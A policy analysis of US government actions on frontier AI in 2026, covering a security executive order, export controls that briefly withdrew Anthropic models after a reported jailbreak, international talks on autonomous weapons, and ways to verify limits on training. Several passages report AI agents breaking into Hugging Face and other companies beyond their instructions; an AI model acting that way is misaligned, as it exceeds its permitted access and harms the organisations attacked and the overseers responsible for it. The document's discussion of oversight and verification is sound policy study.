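The administration had begun to review individual models months before the accord. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026).

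The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then:

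- ask whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- choose those early partners together with the government.

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The government's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that often ignored its instructions but was mediocre at hacking would presumably fall outside the framework. The order addresses one of Amodei's worries, the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, but does not directly address loss of control.

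Early access can also speed up military adoption, since the NSA could have a model for a month or more before Hegseth's 30-day deadline starts. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director saying it wants "access to all the models". The NSA would then be judging the danger of tools it also wants to use. Still, it is a strong candidate for the job, because few other agencies employ people who can test a model's hacking skills at this level.

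The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, lost influence after the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The halt was either temporary or partial, since CAISI's findings on the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 became public in July. The article describes the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to be given more weight. Bessent, who opposes any general pause, thus helped create a process that can delay individual models.

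Later in the summer, the White House told developers that the programme would exclude models with openly published weights. This leaves an odd gap, because open models, unlike closed ones, can't be recalled after release. The administration may not want to burden American open models while they compete with Chinese models it can't review.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

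The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) writes that Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak of Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China gaining access. The Commerce Department reportedly relied on rules meant to keep American technology away from foreign military intelligence. The department never published the letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

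On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. DW reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

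Critics suspected a political motive because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the action as part of the government's feud with Anthropic. Trump's later boast about stopping Anthropic fits this suspicion. But within two weeks the government also held back an OpenAI model, despite having no such feud with OpenAI, and it restored Fable 5 while the lawsuits over the designation continued. The government therefore probably had a real security concern, although the feud may have affected how harshly it acted.

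The shutdown also weakened the US position in its competition with China. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as their foreign customers. A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model does not face this risk.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next model delayed. On 26 June OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE.

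On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made government approval a formal step. OpenAI had complied with a request rather than an order, but the think tank is probably right that the company took into account what had just happened to Anthropic.

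### The request to pause cryptography research

News reports in December revealed that the government had also tried to slow research inside the companies. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results.

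The NSA seems to have asked for less than a complete halt. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency asked the two companies to leave such research to small, clearly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

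On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement that did not announce a pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and are not affected. The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and promised more safeguards to keep models from helping with new attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than intended.

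The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. American officials use much the same argument against a general slowdown, but here the government was asking for restraint. The companies' case is stronger if others are close to the same results, because defenders then need to know which systems are weak. The government's case is stronger if others are years away, because each new result is worth stealing until banks, companies and armed forces have replaced their old encryption. Small teams with restricted access are a sensible compromise, because defenders can keep learning while fewer people know the details.

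### Triggers, decisions and publication

| Measure | What prompted it | Who decided | What the government published |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The hacking ability of Mythos | Trump; the NSA director designates models | The order, but not the test or the framework |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak and fear of Chinese access | Commerce Department | No letter or rule |
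| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A preview of its capabilities for officials | OpenAI, at the government's request | No criteria for approval |
| Cryptography request | Discoveries that could weaken encryption | The NSA | A public warning and guidance on new encryption |
| White House Accord | AI agents' break-ins at private companies | Trump and six companies | The text |

The government has intervened most directly when a model might help someone break into American systems or read American secrets. Its own networks are among the targets, as the test of Mythos on government systems showed. Officials are familiar with this kind of threat, in which a foreign adversary might obtain a weapon.

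The known response was milder when a model did something nobody had asked it to do. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the main public measure was the voluntary accord in September. But VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He does not name the models or give the reasons, so the government may have stopped some of them because of how they behaved.

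These measures also target something other than what Amodei wants to slow. Most delay a release or limit who can use a finished model, and only the cryptography request concerns research. None is known to limit the training of more capable models in general. Delaying releases while security agencies keep early access suits an administration that wants its armed forces to get the best models quickly and adversaries to get them late.

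### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on both left and right call the result a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as creating an involuntary approval system in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress concedes that no single step creates a licensing system but argues that together they do. Congress has not explicitly authorised such a system, and the administration could not lawfully have created one through the order alone, according to Just Security. The administration used export law and informal requests instead.

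A White House official told CNBC in July that the government does not approve or reject releases, that all cooperation is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. This account matches the text of the order but is hard to reconcile with the government's action on 12 June, when it required a licence and overrode a release that had already happened.

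Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. That seems more accurate than "licensing", because a company that applies for a licence usually knows the criteria, the deadline and how to appeal. The interventions have done little to slow the industry as a whole. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new frontier models between September and November.

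The administration finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy on the grounds that nobody has yet found a reliable way to certify a model as safe. The process mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A published test would also help developers train their models to pass it, and might show an adversary what American agencies can detect.

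These reasons justify keeping the tests secret, but not the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She points out that export controls have for decades used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The government could likewise publish the threshold at which an AI model needs review and set fixed deadlines. Without such rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could approve a friendly company's model and block its rival's.

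### Congress and the November elections

Republican leaders in Congress opposed a slowdown too. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium in September, saying that it would let China overtake the United States and that a rushed attempt to regulate AI would lose the race. He wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. Members still introduced several bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Neither goes as far as the Sanders–Casar bill, which would ban superintelligence.

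Some members of Congress could not find out what the framework contained, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask for information about it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made a similar request in September, arguing that Congress needs to see the framework to write rules for frontier AI into law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review. Such a law would still let the government act quickly, as it did in June, but would require officials to justify their decisions.

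Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but notes that it would still need Trump's signature. Committees can demand documents and question officials without his approval, so the new majority can investigate the framework before it is able to pass a replacement.

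## International agreements, military exemptions and verification

Most laws and treaties on AI exempt armed forces. A limit on frontier AI meant to bind the Pentagon or the PLA would have to omit that exemption. The US and Chinese governments would then each need some way to check the other's secret programmes.

### Exemptions in existing AI laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known comprehensive AI law, but Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). The exemption applies whether the user is a ministry or a private contractor.

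artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* contains the lawmakers' reasons. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and public international law already covers defence. This makes sense for weapons, since rules written for hiring software would suit a missile badly. But the law of war deals with how armed forces choose their weapons and carry out attacks. It has no rules on how a company trains a general-purpose model.

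Frontier models are hard to classify because companies sell the same ones to civilians and soldiers. If a port and a navy buy the same planning software, the Act covers only the port's use, because the recital, as DATUREX quotes it, exempts even a civilian product once someone uses it for defence. The developer must still meet the Act's requirements for the version it sells to the port, so the navy gets some benefit from them. A system built only for the navy would be fully exempt. Verfassungsblog adds that national security is hard to separate from public security, and a police unit that tracks terrorists may serve both.

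The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI treaty for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence, and countries may also exclude activities that protect national security, as long as these respect international law and democratic institutions. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This research exclusion matters for a slowdown, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The treaty obliges countries to consider "a moratorium or ban" on uses that are incompatible with human rights, but this obligation does not extend to national defence.

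The American state laws have smaller gaps because they regulate developers rather than users. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the trade site The Paypers. These duties still apply when a company sells to the Pentagon. However, California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and companies may redact their published documents to protect national security. The state can therefore learn how a company manages its models in general, but little about how the military uses them.

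### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on delegating the use of force to machines is an internal Pentagon policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

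The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who must approve development, and he also leads the push for faster AI adoption. Some weapons need no such approval, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

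Weapons must also pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or ask an operator. These standards are demanding, but DOT&E, the independent office that Hegseth cut, is responsible for part of the testing. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

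The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. A model that breaks into foreign networks is therefore exempt. Maven and the Pentagon's Agent Network are probably exempt too, because they recommend targets, while people and other equipment carry out the strikes. Frontier models matter most to the armed forces in cyber operations and targeting.

The directive's central terms are also vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether a human has still chosen those targets. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately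 flexible, because a crew under missile attack has less time than the planners of an air raid. That flexibility is sensible for commanders, but it makes a breach of the directive hard to prove.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. By early December, about three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not seem to have published a new version.

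The military's new targeting doctrine suggests a move toward greater autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes revisions that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. They anticipate systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and warn that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". They also acknowledge serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be current practice, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

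Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he was not very worried about a new version, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thinks Congress should put human judgement into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would do so. Liang reports that the bill would require weapons to have a way for humans to intervene and records of how they selected targets, and would require the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon much more freedom to write its own rules.

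### Talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not define control or provide a way to verify it. It also covers only the decision, not the warning systems and advice that lead up to it, so a president with minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would still formally be the one deciding.

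American policy on human control of nuclear decisions is now less certain. The White House memorandum of June 2026 revoked Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. It also revoked the guidance issued under the 2024 memorandum, which had forbidden agencies to remove humans from nuclear decisions. The Senate bill would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but would still allow it to help choose targets.

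Xi visited the United States in September 2026. MeriTalk reported that Senator Sanders had urged the two presidents to negotiate an international pause. They instead agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay.

If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American state operation and retaliate. A prompt explanation through the channel could prevent this, and both sides would benefit from giving one. But Washington can only explain an attack it knows about, and OpenAI did not find its agents until after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

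Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

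If Bessent is right, the understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers conventional weapons. It may still change little, since "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person switched on the weapon. Leaders can reach unwritten understandings quickly and without a political fight at home, but neither side can show that the other has broken one.

Beijing's complaint that Amodei's plan is confrontational has some merit, because slowing everyone while restricting China's access to chips would help preserve the current order. China prefers a global forum, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Aditya Sinha makes a similar complaint on India's behalf in The New Indian Express, pointing out that every measure for slowing China would also slow other countries trying to catch up. A pacing agreement that offered those countries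 nothing in return would have few supporters outside the United States and Europe.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Delegates to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 had a draft to work from. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on the elements of possible rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

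Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly and that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one country can block a proposal.

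The countries agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, after which the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" that keeps a treaty possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. A mandate to draft rules goes further than discussing them, but the countries that refused negotiations this year can refuse again in 2028.

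The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and few countries there oppose resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries supported one, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States voted in favour that year but against a similar resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons.

Supporters could also leave the consensus process, as governments did when they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the leading producers, but it might shrink their export market and make their allies less willing to accept the weapons.

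Meanwhile, the weapons are spreading. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties recorded in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not separate them from drones that people steered, so it is clearer evidence of the harm from drones in general than of the harm from autonomy.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), deals with military AI more broadly and produces only voluntary declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023, but China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States and China, which have the largest military AI programmes, both refused.

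None of these talks would slow frontier AI development, because they concern how armed forces use machines. Any agreement they produced would also be hard to verify. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission with a human only supervising, although in practice an operator has had to approve each attack. An inspector could examine such a drone and find nothing wrong, and its owner could turn off the approval requirement the next day.

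### What inspectors could count

A limit on training would be easier to check, because large training runs need a lot of equipment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training and some kinds of research. They make verification central to the agreement because the two countries do not trust each other.

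The table gives a rough estimate of the equipment a developer would have to hide to finish a training run in about a month. The estimate is based on the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022 that can perform about 10^15 operations per second. A training run uses perhaps 40% of that capacity, and each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

| Size of the training run | Chips | Power |
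|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts |

The smallest run uses about as much power as a medium-sized factory and would be easy to miss. The largest needs the output of a big power station, which satellites and electricity records would reveal. A developer could make a run harder to detect by using newer chips, which need less power for the same work, or by using a tenth of the chips for ten months. Limits on the very largest runs are therefore the easiest to check.

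Chips are the best starting point for verification because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and later confirm where it is. Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location. But a register would miss many of the chips already in use, as well as those supplied by smugglers and by Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Companies can also rent chips abroad, as Chinese developers have done in Malaysia.

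Registered chips still have to show what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit described a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings.
3. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to explain the fingerprints on them.
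4. They repeat small parts of the recorded runs and check that the results match.

Sampling makes this practical. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, or 0.03% of the total, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the offending chips (1 − 0.99^300). If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance. The method does not work on unregistered chips.

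| What to check | Method | Stage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power | Satellite images, electricity records | In use | Cannot show what the computers are doing |
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, factory registers, location software | Partly in use | Smuggling, old stock and rented chips |
| Size of training runs | Chip logs, repeated samples of training | Research | Needs access to data centres and tamper-proof chips |
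| Safety practices and internal use of AI | Embedded evaluators, whistleblowers | First trials at companies | Depends on the company's permission |
| Military use | Incident reports, records of target selection | Mostly proposals | Secrecy, and software that owners can change quickly |

No government has yet used chip logs to check a rival. Governments could use satellites and trade records now, but a reliable system for checking training runs would take years to build and would have to withstand intelligence agencies' attempts to defeat it.

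### What nobody can see from outside

Amodei's "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to verify than a cap on training. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from the outside "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". AI can also speed up research without a large training run, for instance when thousands of agents design experiments and write code. That work uses the same chips in the same way as an ordinary commercial service.

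There is also no agreed unit for the rate of self-improvement. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, even though the company cooperated and gave it deep access. A treaty that capped the speed-up at 1.5 times would be impossible to enforce with a measurement this uncertain.

Governments could limit inputs such as computing power instead, but Amodei concedes that such limits may be "gameable". Better algorithms weaken them over time. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 operations would, after two years, permit training that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would need a new agreement.

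Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They can read internal plans and talk to researchers, so they may notice activity that satellites cannot detect. Their main weakness is that they may not be independent. Sinha writes that the company they assess keeps a "narrow" power to remove information from their reports. He also cites David Sacks's point that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A rival government is unlikely to trust such evaluators unless it has helped choose them.

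### Lessons from the test ban and SALT

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Sinha concludes that it "banned only what could be seen". The three countries left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check them. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

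The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow weapons development. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later tests were underground. A limit on the parts of AI development that outsiders can observe could similarly reduce public releases of powerful models while development continued out of sight.

Amodei offers the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) as a model for his speed limit. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of silos and submarine tubes for launching long-range missiles. Satellites could count these, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals grew by thousands. Under a cap on chips or data centres, AI developers would be similarly tempted to improve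 their algorithms, which the cap would not limit.

SALT is therefore a good precedent for capping computing power but a poor one for limiting the pace of AI development. It also took two and a half years to negotiate, even though both sides already understood the equipment.

Later treaties allowed closer inspection. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and checked what came out of its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This is the nearest precedent for rivals hosting each other's embedded evaluators. The missile inspectors had an easier job than AI evaluators would, because a missile has to leave through a gate on a truck or train, while a model's weights can be copied onto a few small drives.

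The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for about two decades after signing it. Laboratories, like AI models, have legitimate uses that make a violation easy to disguise. Amodei's easiest proposal for an agreement with China, a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, would have the same weakness.

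### A civilian limit with a military exemption

The hardest case is a law or treaty that slows civilian frontier AI but exempts armed forces. Governments could agree on it more easily than on a general limit, and they could take the wording from existing AI laws. But a government could get around the limit by continuing the restricted work as a classified programme.

The United States is already preparing much of what such a programme would need. The White House memorandum allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products don't suit a mission, and orders a plan for high-security advanced computing facilities. It also has a classified annex. By the rough figures above, one of the Pentagon's planned national computing centres, at 100 megawatts, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about four days and one of 10^26 in about 40.

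The government would find it harder to obtain the people and methods. Frontier companies employ most of the leading researchers and spend far more on infrastructure than the Pentagon does. The simplest solution would be to hire the companies to do the restricted work under defence contracts. A firm could then continue that work without slowing down in a secure building while its civilian side respected the limit. If staff or techniques moved between the two, the civilian models would also benefit.

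Such a move would have drawbacks for a government that wants the best models. Secrecy would cut the programme off from most customers, whose payments and feedback help companies improve their products, and many researchers might refuse to join. A classified programme would therefore probably advance more slowly than the industry does today. It would also have fewer outsiders watching for agents that exceed their instructions.

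The exemption would damage an agreement with China even if neither side used it. In the race models, a government willing to pause may still race if it doubts that its rival will. Beijing could see that American companies had slowed down and still suspect that the work had moved to a military site. Washington would have at least as much reason to suspect the PLA, which publishes less and can call on civilian companies through military-civil fusion.

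Embedded evaluators could in principle follow the work into a classified programme. About six Anthropic engineers reportedly already work inside the NSA, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes their task as offensive cyber operations. But engineers who help an agency have a different job from evaluators who may criticise it. Evaluators with security clearances could report to the agency or to congressional committees, but not to the public.

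Government auditors may be better placed than private evaluators, since the GAO has cleared staff and reports to Congress. Its October review also supports giving them access. Six of the ten officials the GAO questioned said their teams had identified risks in using their AI projects in operations, according to KJZZ. The GAO would need many more technical specialists to examine the training of a frontier model, but it would not need a company's permission.

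Domestic oversight of this kind would help Americans trust the programme, but it would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to believe a report by cleared American officials. Rival states would need a way to confirm one fact without revealing others. Nuclear scientists have worked on devices that confirm an object is a warhead without revealing its design. Nobody has built a similar device for AI that both governments trust, but one could show how much computing power a military data centre had used for training without revealing the data, the weights or the purpose.

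American policy also rules out some technical ways of enforcing a limit. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. A chip that stopped working when its owner broke a treaty would violate that requirement, and the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an enemy might trigger the shutdown during a war. A device that only reported computing use would be easier to accept, though it could still reveal when a military project was speeding up.

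A narrower exemption would avoid part of the problem. Governments could let armed forces use any existing model but apply limits on large training runs to every data centre, whoever owns it. The Pentagon could keep adopting models and keep its operations secret, but it could not train a more powerful model than companies were allowed to. The Pentagon would have to accept inspectors or monitoring devices at a small number of very large sites, as would China, and neither government has offered to do so.
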